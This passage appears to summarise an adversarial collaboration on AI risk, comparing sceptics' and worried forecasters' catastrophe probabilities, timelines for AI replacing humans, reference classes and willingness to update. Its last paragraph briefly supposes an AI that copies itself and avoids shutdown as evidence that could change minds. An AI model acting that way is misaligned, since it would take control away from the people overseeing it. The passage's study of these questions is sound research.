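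The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much more about timing than about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

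The groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously a bias.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That could be sensible trust in well-informed colleagues or the start of a cascade.

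The project's results were published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). *Why They Disagree* later reached a similar conclusion from the podcasts, that people mostly disagree about what AI will do, not about whether extinction would be bad. The lack of agreement is fairly normal for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) found that scholars who had completed one usually understood the problem more deeply afterward, but that there was usually no clear winner.

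Evidence about AI itself may do more to change the sceptics' minds. Theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade them, but they said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that answering one of their best short-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030.
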